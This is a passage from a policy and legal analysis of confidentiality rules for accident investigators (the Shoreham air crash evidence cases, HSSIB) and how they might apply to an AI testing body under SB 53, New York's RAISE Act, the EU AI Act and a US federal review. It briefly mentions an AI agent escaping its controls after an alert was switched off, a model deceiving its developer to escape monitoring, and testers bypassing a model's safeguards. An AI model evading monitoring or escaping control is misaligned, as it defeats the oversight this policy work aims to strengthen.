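The rules on air accidents come from the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and the UK applies them through its own regulations and others inherited from the EU. They protect witness statements, medical details, investigators' notes and opinions, draft reports, and sound and image recordings from the cockpit. Staff of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) who knowingly release this material without authority commit an offence, as does anyone who received it from them and passes it on.

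The High Court can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the "adverse domestic and international impact" on the investigation or future ones. The international impact matters because the AAIB relies on foreign investigators and manufacturers for evidence.

The AAIB must publish a report on the causes of an accident, with safety recommendations where appropriate, but may not apportion blame or liability. The report can include protected records only where they are relevant to its analysis. Unlike HSSIB's reports, the AAIB's are admissible in civil claims. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2014 in *Rogers v Hoyle* and noted that most claims from air accidents settle on the basis of AAIB reports. A published report can therefore help injured people who never see the interviews behind it.

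### Who sought the Shoreham evidence

On 22 August 2015 a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in West Sussex, killing 11 people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. The aircraft had no flight recorder, but two cameras in the cockpit had filmed the display. The AAIB obtained the film, and over the next seven years several people asked the High Court to order its disclosure.

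| Applicant | Material sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sussex Police, 2016 | Hill's statements to the AAIB | Refused |
| Sussex Police, 2016 | Cockpit film | Released, with conditions |
| Sussex Police, 2016 | Test flight and engineering reports | Refused |
| BBC and Press Association, 2019 | Cockpit film shown to the jury | Refused |
| Senior Coroner for West Sussex, 2022 | Cockpit film, ten expert reports and trial transcripts | Refused |

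The police application was the first of its kind in England and Wales. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), Mr Justice Singh, with whom the Lord Chief Justice agreed, said it was "almost inconceivable" that the court should release statements made to the AAIB. Releasing them would discourage people from speaking candidly in future. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel answers and does not clearly warn people, as the police must, that what they say may become evidence. The police could interview Hill themselves, and had done so.

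The film was different because it recorded events as they happened and could be valuable to the police. Hill had also fitted the cameras voluntarily, for leisure and commercial reasons. Singh was not persuaded that releasing this film would stop other pilots from installing cameras for their own purposes. The court's reasons for refusing to release the test flight and engineering reports are in a confidential annex.

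The police could share the film only with their experts, prosecutors and any defendants, and had to return it after the criminal case. They later admitted keeping copies, in serious breach of the order. The police and prosecutors had also failed to get permission to use the film at trial, so Mr Justice Edis had to grant permission after swearing in the jury. In March 2019 the jury acquitted Hill of 11 counts of manslaughter.

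During the trial, the BBC and the Press Association asked to publish the film that the jury had seen. Edis had to decide whether the benefits of publication would outweigh any adverse effect on future air safety investigations, according to the Law Gazette. He recognised a strong presumption that reporters should have access to evidence shown in a criminal court, but refused the request.

The coroner, Penelope Schofield, wanted the film so that she could examine a theory that Hill's brain had been short of oxygen. A friend of Hill's, a children's cancer doctor, had suggested that Hill might have reduced the blood supply to his brain by tilting his head. Hill and three bereaved families supported her application.

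The court refused disclosure in *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022). Under an earlier ruling about a fatal crash in Norfolk, a coroner should not reinvestigate the cause of an air accident without credible evidence that the AAIB's work was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". The judges held that the doctor's paper was not such evidence, because he was neither independent nor an expert in the subject. The AAIB had already considered whether Hill was impaired and had reviewed the question again after the trial. Disclosure would therefore bring no public benefit to weigh against the harm.

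The court accepted that releasing the film could discourage pilots from fitting cameras voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with its 2016 finding about the same film. The different results are easier to understand when the benefits of disclosure are compared. The police needed evidence for a possible homicide trial, while the coroner wanted to reopen a question that specialists had twice examined. Schofield completed the inquests without the film and concluded in December 2022 that the 11 men had been unlawfully killed.

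### Does protection make people more candid?

The courts in both Shoreham cases accepted that disclosure would make future witnesses less cooperative, but neither judgment gives figures. The AAIB's main witness in 2022, Julian Firth, said he knew of cases in which the release of cockpit recordings had influenced crews who were able to alter such recordings. He also said several experts had told him they would not help the AAIB again after their role became known in an inquest. Firth is a senior investigator who was speaking from direct experience, and the pilots' union supported his evidence. But the AAIB and the union were both opposing or criticising disclosure, and nobody counted how often people had cooperated as usual.

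In Canada, the Ontario Court of Appeal was less willing to assume that releasing cockpit voice recordings would make crews less open. In 2010 it upheld the release of a recording for a damages claim, and noted that the trial judge had received no evidence of such an effect.

Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, gave people who reported protection from punishment, and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system. This comparison has no control group, and the law changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from confidentiality. Some of it probably came from the new duty to report.

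The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in the 1970s and gave it to the space agency NASA to run, partly because pilots might not trust the regulator. NASA has since received more than two million reports. That total is evidence that people will use such a system on a large scale, but not of how many would have reported without confidentiality. Pilots also have a separate incentive to report, because doing so can spare them some penalties for an unintentional breach.

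In health care, the evidence that staff fear speaking up is stronger than the evidence that legal protection reduces that fear. Nearly two-fifths of NHS staff say they do not feel safe to speak up about concerns, according to staff survey results cited in Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). Benneyworth told MPs there was "no doubt" that legal protection improved safety and said that organisations across the country now invited HSSIB to visit. She offered no comparison with investigations that lacked protection, but researchers may be able to make one. National maternity investigations began in 2018 without the same legal secrecy, so researchers could compare how fully staff answered questions in the two systems, allowing for differences between the cases.

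By the end of September 2027, the government must review how effectively HSSIB carries out its investigations. Current evidence makes it plausible that protecting individuals encourages them to report, especially when they are also protected from punishment. The evidence on whether a secrecy law makes interviews more truthful is much weaker.

### The objection from patients and families

Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), a charity for people harmed by health care, opposed the secrecy rules from the start. Its *HSSIB briefing 19.10.17* (2017) argued that investigations would be worse because families who could not see the evidence could not correct mistakes in it, and warned that injured people might lose evidence they needed to claim compensation. In 2018 its chief executive, Peter Walsh, told a parliamentary committee that secrecy would create a more adversarial atmosphere and encourage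 legal action (AvMA, *Parliament told ‘Safe Space’ would destroy confidence in the NHS*).

The University of Michigan's experience gives that last argument some support. Its hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. A study published in 2010 found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan. The programme concerned what hospitals told patients, so it did not test whether investigators should release confidential interviews.

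The government replied that staff needed more confidence that investigators would not use their information unfairly. Its *HSSIB safe space fact sheet* compared the proposal to the rules for air and marine accidents. That early version of the proposal would also have let approved NHS trusts investigate their own incidents in secret, which gave families a stronger reason to object. Parliament limited the protection to HSSIB in the 2022 Act.

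Families can still get information in other ways. HSSIB does not replace a hospital's own investigation, and its secrecy rule does not stop patients from requesting their medical records from the hospital. HSSIB must also publish a process for involving patients and families as far as is reasonable and practicable. These safeguards answer much of the objection about documents that exist elsewhere, but they do not help a family if the only useful account is one that a nurse gave HSSIB in confidence.

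Public bodies also wanted access to the protected evidence. The government first planned to exempt coroners from the ban on disclosure, but the Medical Defence Union, which represents doctors in legal disputes, campaigned for stronger protection, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*. The health service ombudsman supported an amendment that would have given it access, according to PHSO's *Briefing for Peers on the Health and Care Bill*. The final Act gave neither coroners nor the ombudsman a special exception, so both have to persuade the High Court to allow disclosure.

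### Would it work for AI developers?

The comparison is strongest for reports of accidents and near misses. An engineer who switched off an alert before an AI agent escaped its controls may fear dismissal, much like a nurse who gave the wrong drug. A government tester may have the same fear, as AISI's accident in July 2026 illustrates.

The agent's logs need less protection than these people's statements because, like the Shoreham film, they record events as they happen, and developers keep them for their own purposes. A developer that expected the police or a court to obtain its logs might keep fewer, but Parliament could require it to keep them, as aviation law does for many flight recorders.

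The comparison is weaker when the source is the company. A developer has lawyers to review what it says and, even when promised secrecy, has commercial reasons to present its product favourably. Aircraft manufacturers have commercial interests too, and the High Court accepted that wider disclosure would lead more witnesses to consult their employers and lawyers before speaking to the AAIB. But air crash investigators can examine the wreckage without the manufacturer's approval, whereas AISI often needs the developer to supply the model. The argument that secrecy keeps developers cooperating with voluntary tests is therefore about access to models, and evidence that pilots report more mistakes under legal protection does little to support it.

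Company secrecy also does more harm to the public. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB names neither individuals nor organisations in its reports. This works when the same fault occurs in hospitals across the country and needs a national remedy, but it would not help someone choosing between two AI models. The AAIB's practice is closer to what that person needs, since its Shoreham report identified the type of aircraft and the manoeuvre without blaming the pilot.

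Routine testing fits the pattern least well. Most evaluations involve only a model, a set of tasks and a score, with no accident and no witness who is afraid to speak. If an AI body applied HSSIB's rules to all its work, it would have to protect ordinary scores as strictly as a witness's admission of error. HSSIB's duty to publish also begins when it completes an investigation into a particular incident, so that duty would not fit a programme that tests each new version of a model.

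Even after a real accident, an AI investigator would have to report sooner than the AAIB usually can. The final Shoreham report appeared about 18 months after the crash. The AAIB published three short bulletins in the meantime, and HSSIB can publish interim reports with findings and recommendations. An AI body could do the same while its investigators continued to interview the engineers in confidence.

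## Confidentiality in frontier AI rules in the United States and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have written rules specifically for frontier models, whereas the British secrecy rules for banks, mergers, hospitals and air crashes would all need adapting to AI. Each of the three requires developers to publish some information and send other information to an authority in confidence. The US federal government also began reviewing unreleased models in 2026, but it has not published the terms of those reviews. Many of these developers also deal with AISI, so what they must publish abroad affects what they can claim is secret in Britain.

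### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these larger companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft.

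Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. The report must state the release date (a), the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish an outside evaluator's scores (b) or the computing power used in training (e).

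In California, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let AISI test a model for six weeks without having to publish anything there. But a launch restricted to selected customers appears to count as deployment, because the definition covers making a model available to any third party for use.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A safeguard design (c) could therefore stay secret, but readers would normally learn that the developer had removed something.

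Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law, does not apply to these reports or to whistleblowing reports that employees make under the related labour law.

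This exemption covers the whole report and involves no weighing of the public interest, much like section 44 of FOIA. But the California Legislature noted in its summary of the bill that the state constitution requires a law limiting access to official documents to include findings that justify the limit. Parliament does not have to make such findings when it creates a statutory bar.

The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblowing reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. Foreign governments are not on the list, so AISI could not expect to receive a report this way.

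From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

The report may omit many events that readers would call AI incidents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on a very large scale. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack. The Act probably would not have covered AISI's testing accident in July either.

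In August, OpenAI called for amendments to expand the Act's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These plans may require developers to report more.

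### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The new version closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers will have to publish a framework and risk information about new models, but they will be able to redact secrets much as they can under California's law.

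New York's rules differ from California's in who receives information from developers and how quickly. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the department is due to report annually.

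The department already keeps its bank examination reports confidential, and it may treat AI information the same way. New York's ordinary freedom of information law will at least let it withhold trade secrets in incident reports, along with information whose disclosure would seriously damage a company's competitive position. How much the public sees beyond the published documents will depend partly on the department's rules.

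Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed an Act to override these laws. If it did, documents that developers had already published would stay public, but developers could disclose less about their next models.

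### The EU AI Act and Article 78

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives officials much greater access than either state does. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can learn about a model well before launch.

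The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documentation, which for these models includes the computing power used and the known or estimated energy consumption (e). It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the developer's systems or to the source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches including refusing access. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act sought delays mainly for high-risk AI systems and did not change this timetable for general-purpose models.

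Article 78 governs what happens to the information. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work. They must protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
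- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects intellectual property and trade secrets, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings as the law allows. Article 78 is looser than Part 9 of the Enterprise Act because it has no detailed list of permitted grounds for disclosure and creates no criminal offence. However, the EU treaties separately bind officials to professional secrecy.

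Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary and to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act restricts the use of a file indefinitely but does not require anyone to destroy it. Deletion protects a safeguard design (c) better than any penalty for leaking it, but it could also destroy evidence for a later inquiry. The Financial Services Authority could not have written its long report on RBS if it had deleted the bank's papers when it decided to take no action.

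Members of the public can ask the Commission for documents under a separate EU regulation. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. EU courts have let the Commission presume that documents in merger files are confidential, and it would probably argue for the same presumption for documents about AI models.

### What the Code of Practice keeps from the public

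The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act.

Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a detailed Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The Model Report covers how the developer tested the model, what it found, which safeguards it uses and why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer also reports serious incidents to the AI Office, with an initial report due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

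Under the Code, developers need to publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's law is stricter because every large developer must publish and must explain its redactions. A company selling the same model in both places will probably publish one document, so European readers may learn more because of Californian law than because of the Code.

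| Information | California's SB 53 | EU Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (a) | Public by launch | Commission may learn of the model earlier |
| Test results (b) | Public summary of the developer's results | Full account to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Safeguard design (c) | Public description, with explained redactions | Full account to the AI Office, outline for the public |
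| Unfixed weakness (d) | Confidential report only if part of a critical safety incident | To the AI Office in the Model Report or after a serious incident |
| Computing and energy (e) | No duty to publish | Documentation available to the AI Office |

The Code allows a developer to redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only where national security laws require this. If the US government classified the results of its own tests on a model, European officials might not see them.

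### The unpublished federal framework

President Trump created the federal review by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. The order requires suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure terms and rules out a compulsory licence.

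Around 1 August, officials completed the framework that fills in these details and showed it to a selected group of companies. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some participants were working largely from memory and that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

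The framework was not classified then, but an official told The Next Web that this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. In June, officials had also directed CAISI, the federal testing institute, to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework under the American Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), argues that the government is choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies can release products. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

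On 30 October the administration refused that too, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) described the government's index of the withheld records. The 30 records came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft order and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access.

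The government's reasons for withholding the partner lists are much better than its reasons for withholding the framework. It said it had derived the lists from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing them would help rivals and tell hackers which organisations held a powerful unreleased model. For the framework, the government relied partly on the US national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August, unless the government classified the framework later or part of it is classified. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

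### Objections from left and right

Twenty-eight organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) on 9 September. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security, but argued that it had a duty to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the review.

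Supporters of free markets objected that companies could not know what rules they faced. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the arrangement was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said it violated the rule of law.

Other critics were more concerned about the safety of the models. An article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said that the leaked details left many of the main safety concerns unaddressed. Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a comparison with banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation and savers need to know that their banks meet strong standards. The Bank of England's practice supports the comparison, since the Bank publishes its stress test scenario and each bank's minimum capital but keeps other supervisory information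 secret.

Critics on both sides also worried about competition. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. Semafor reported that companies that had not seen the terms might decline to take part, defeating the purpose of a voluntary scheme.

The administration can fairly argue that publishing the threshold would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous. That would justify withholding the threshold, but not the rules on who may see a company's model or how long officials may keep it. AISI publishes more about its findings than the White House does, but it also keeps its testing terms secret.

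### Published abroad, confidential in Britain

When a developer publishes a transparency report for a new model to comply with SB 53, anyone in Britain can read it, so its contents lack the quality of confidence that *Coco v Clark* requires. The Cabinet Office could not withhold the same facts under section 41 of FOIA, and would struggle to show commercial harm under section 43. It might still decline to send them, because section 21 exempts information that the requester can reasonably get elsewhere. The statutory bars on disclosure by the CMA, the financial regulators and HSSIB would not protect these facts either, because none of them covers information that someone has lawfully made public.

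Publishing a summary does not make all the underlying information public. If a developer publishes only that its model stayed below a danger threshold for cyber attacks, AISI's figures for the model's success rate on each task may still be confidential. Officials would have to compare the summary with the unpublished document passage by passage. The more the summary reveals, the harder it is to show that releasing the rest would do any damage.

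A developer that redacts a passage under California's rules and gives a reason also provides evidence that it has tried to keep the information secret, which is part of the UK test for a trade secret. But the developer chooses its own redactions, and a UK tribunal would still have to judge for itself the likely harm from disclosure.

The public report might also contradict what AISI found. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so AISI's score (b) could be evidence that the developer had broken Californian law. AISI has no gateway for sending that score to California's Attorney General. It could ask the developer to correct the report, or send the score anyway and rely on the public interest defence in the law of confidence.

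The Court of Appeal's decision in *Woodward v Hutchins* (1977) would help with that defence. A former press agent had sold stories about Tom Jones and other singers to a newspaper. The court refused to stop publication, partly because the singers had sought favourable publicity and the public had an interest in hearing the truth. Later judges have treated the decision with caution, but there is a stronger reason to correct a false claim about a product's safety than a flattering image of a singer.

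Foreign publication duties do little to weaken a developer's claim to secrecy in Britain during a six-week test before launch. California requires publication only once a model is deployed, and under the EU Code developers give early information to officials, not to the public.

### Information that arrives with conditions

A UK body might want the confidential material that foreign authorities receive under these laws. Article 78 lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU, where necessary, if they have an arrangement with them guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. AISI may not qualify even with such an arrangement, because it is not a regulator. A statutory body with regulatory functions would have a better chance, and a British law that clearly protected foreign information would make the arrangement easier to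 negotiate.

The American position is less clear. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The UK did not respond to Axios' requests for comment. AISI's difficulties over Mythos 5.1 the following month gave little reason to assume that foreign governments could be trusted partners.

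Any results from either side would probably come with limits on who could read them and for what purpose. Suppose CAISI told AISI in confidence about an unfixed weakness (d) in a model that British hospitals used. A gateway in a future UK Act might permit AISI to warn the hospitals, but if CAISI had forbidden onward disclosure, doing so would break a promise to an ally and might end the sharing. AISI would need to agree terms for urgent warnings before it accepted the information. FOIA's exemption for international relations would also make it hard for outsiders to discover that AISI knew about the weakness.

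If AISI's own testers found the same weakness a week later, they would want to act on their own finding without asking the US government. To do so safely, AISI would need dated test records and a way to show that the testers had not relied on the American warning. The developer might reasonably suspect that they had if the same small team had handled both the warning and the tests.

It would often be simpler to ask the developer for a copy of what it had sent abroad. Article 78 binds the authorities and others who apply the Act, but does not stop a company from sharing its own Model Report. The report is already written, so providing a copy would take little effort. AISI cannot be as sure that a developer is free to share papers prepared for the American review, because the nondisclosure terms are not public and may bind the developer as well as the government.

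## How the regimes compare, and what a clause for an AI body could say

Copies of foreign safety reports would help a British body, but most of the information it held would still come from its own tests. In a hypothetical case, a developer lends a UK body an unreleased model for six weeks. The model completes seven of the 10 stages of a simulated attack on a company's network, and the testers find a way past its safeguards after six hours. The body's options would then depend on which set of existing rules Parliament had copied for it.

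### One test under four sets of rules

The table assumes a statutory body, subject to FOIA, whose functions include testing models and informing the public about their risks. Parliament has given it the rules of the CMA, the financial regulators, the amended NIS Regulations or HSSIB, with little changed beyond the names. The model launches in two weeks. The developer has published nothing about it, has not fixed the weakness and refuses consent to any disclosure. "Share" means pass to another regulator, and "forced release" means release in answer to a FOIA or environmental information request. A question mark shows where a court could easily decide the other way.

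| Information | Action | Competition | Financial | Cyber | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Launch date | Publish | Unlikely | No | No | Only in the final report |
| (a) | Share | Yes | Listed bodies | Yes, for security | Unlikely |
| (a) | Forced release | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| (b) Test results | Publish | Yes, after weighing harm | Yes? | Yes? | Compulsory in the final report |
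| (b) | Share | Yes | Listed bodies? | Yes | Not before launch? |
| (b) | Forced release | No? | No? | Unlikely | No |
| (c) Safeguard design | Publish | In outline | No | No | In outline, if needed |
| (c) | Share | Necessary parts | Listed bodies | Relevant parts | Unlikely |
| (c) | Forced release | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| (d) Unfixed weakness | Publish | No | No | No | In outline |
| (d) | Share | Yes | Listed bodies? | Yes | Not before launch? |
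| (d) | Forced release | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| (e) Computing and energy | Publish | As a range | In pooled totals | Unlikely | If relevant to the findings |
| (e) | Share | Yes | Listed bodies | For security or data centre policy | Unlikely |
| (e) | Forced release | Energy only? | Energy only? | Energy only? | Energy only? |

No court has applied these rules to an AI evaluation, so even the entries without a question mark are predictions.

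The law is least clear on test results, which the public has most reason to want. The competition and financial rules may not cover a score that the body's own staff worked out. If a court decided that they did not, the body could publish the score unless the law of confidence prevented it. To refuse a request for the score, the body would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions, which would probably be enough before the model's launch.

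HSSIB's rules avoid this doubt because they cover everything the body holds. They are the strictest of the four during an investigation, but only they would require the body to publish its findings at the end. The table assumes that Parliament has replaced HSSIB's "patient safety incident" with something like "evaluation", because a planned test involves no accident and so would never trigger the duty to report.

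If the clause copied HSSIB's exception for urgent warnings, it would apply only to a serious and continuing risk, which an unreleased model arguably does not yet pose. On a strict reading, the body could not tell the energy regulator about the six-hour weakness until the model was on sale and attackers could use it, unless the same method also worked on a model already on the market. Adding the words "or likely" to the exception would fix this.

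Under the financial rules, sharing depends almost entirely on whether ministers have listed the recipient. If an AI body had the same rules, and ministers had listed the energy regulator but left out the Care Quality Commission, it could pass on a warning for power stations but couldn't send the Commission the same warning for hospitals. It might argue that warning hospitals was one of its own functions, but after *Ingenious Media* few lawyers would advise relying on that argument at short notice.

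The cyber rules allow the most sharing of the launch date. Telling the water regulator that a model with strong hacking capabilities will be on sale in two weeks serves a security purpose and lets water companies bring forward their repairs. The rules have no general bar on disclosure, so the body would have to rely on FOIA's exemptions to protect the safeguard design, but the exemption for confidential information should be enough.

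Energy figures get the same answer in every column because the environmental rules override statutory bars.

### What the current proposals say about secrecy

Three British proposals from the autumn of 2026 would give officials or outside experts more access to frontier models. The government has refused to support the proposal with the most detailed rules on what happens to information obtained through that access.

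The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent verification of safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. None of the ten headings covers confidentiality or publication, though one covers whistleblower protection. Closing any of those three gaps would raise the issue. Verifying a safety claim requires seeing the evidence for it, and a company that must report an incident will want to know who will read the report.

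The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. In the invented test, the developer might announce that its safeguards are strong while the body knows they fail in six hours. If the law prevented the body from contradicting the announcement, customers would hear only the developer's account, even if the verification had been fully independent.

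In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to assess the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against evidence about companies' testing and incident reporting. It began its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of four large developers and AISI. The committee intends its report to be the first in a series, so it has time to address the confidentiality and disclosure of model information held by public bodies.

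The MP Alex Sobel was due to present the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. It would ban the development of AI able to overpower or evade the state. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the right approach but was exploring narrower measures on national security. The campaign group ControlAI has published a draft of the bill, but the text presented to Parliament may differ.

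ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* mainly restricts how officials use information. They may use what they obtain through monitoring, inspections and tests only for functions under the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. This is close to a statutory version of the rule in *Marcel*. The draft does not make it an offence for an official to leak information, and it does not mention trade secrets. Inspectors must have regard to protecting legally privileged information and national security, but need not consider a company's commercial interests. The Act's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, so a court might decide that warning a hospital about an ordinary software flaw fell outside that purpose.

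The draft's rules on testing protect the test more than the developer. An inspector could order the developer not to watch an evaluation or keep its detailed results. The Home Secretary could disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions", and would have to ensure that nobody could infer the content or structure of the test. These rules would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. But publishing a result such as "seven of 10 stages" reveals that the test has 10 stages, so the Home Secretary might be able to say only that the model did well. If an inspector used the power fully, the developer could also learn that its safeguards had failed but not how to repair them.

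Parliament and foreign governments would get more information. The Intelligence and Security Committee would receive the government's full emergency plans, subject to confidentiality conditions, and Parliament as a whole would receive a summary. The Home Secretary could share information from an annual risk report with any state if doing so would materially reduce the risk, whereas the Cyber Bill proposal limits sharing to a list of countries. The draft also requires a scheme to ensure that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents. Apart from anonymous channels for whistleblowers, the draft does not provide the secrecy that HSSIB offers its witnesses.

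The third proposal comes from Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, who spoke in Qatar on 5 December. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reported that she wanted developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to open their models to independent testers before release. The aim was to involve outsiders while companies could still fix problems, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). A leaked weakness (d) would also do most damage at that stage.

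Business Quarter reports that Metreweli's speech drew a comparison with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but its account includes no proposal on what the researchers could publish. Britain's medicines regulator offers a useful precedent. It publishes its assessment of each newly authorised drug after removing commercially confidential information. Metreweli also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent worldwide on AI. A body with AISI's budget would struggle to examine as many confidentiality claims as the CMA does, so it would need simpler rules.

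### A bar, and how much it should cover

A statutory bar would protect developers by making ordinary commercial leaks a crime, which they are not under present law. It might also persuade the European Commission to share what it receives under Article 78. But a bar would remove FOIA's public interest test, could remove whistleblowers' protection, and would give officials a personal reason to keep quiet. Developers have also given AISI prototypes and safeguard designs without a statutory bar.

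Parliament could limit the bar on disclosure to information "obtained from a developer" and "any method of defeating a safeguard that remains effective". Safeguard designs, computing figures and unfixed weaknesses would then be secret, while the body's scores and conclusions would stay under the ordinary law. Developers would object that a score can reveal a secret. This is sometimes true, but FOIA's exemption for commercial harm already covers that case, at least until launch. Part 9 has no defence for an official who reasonably believed that a gateway applied, but the new offence could include one.

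### A harm test or a closed list

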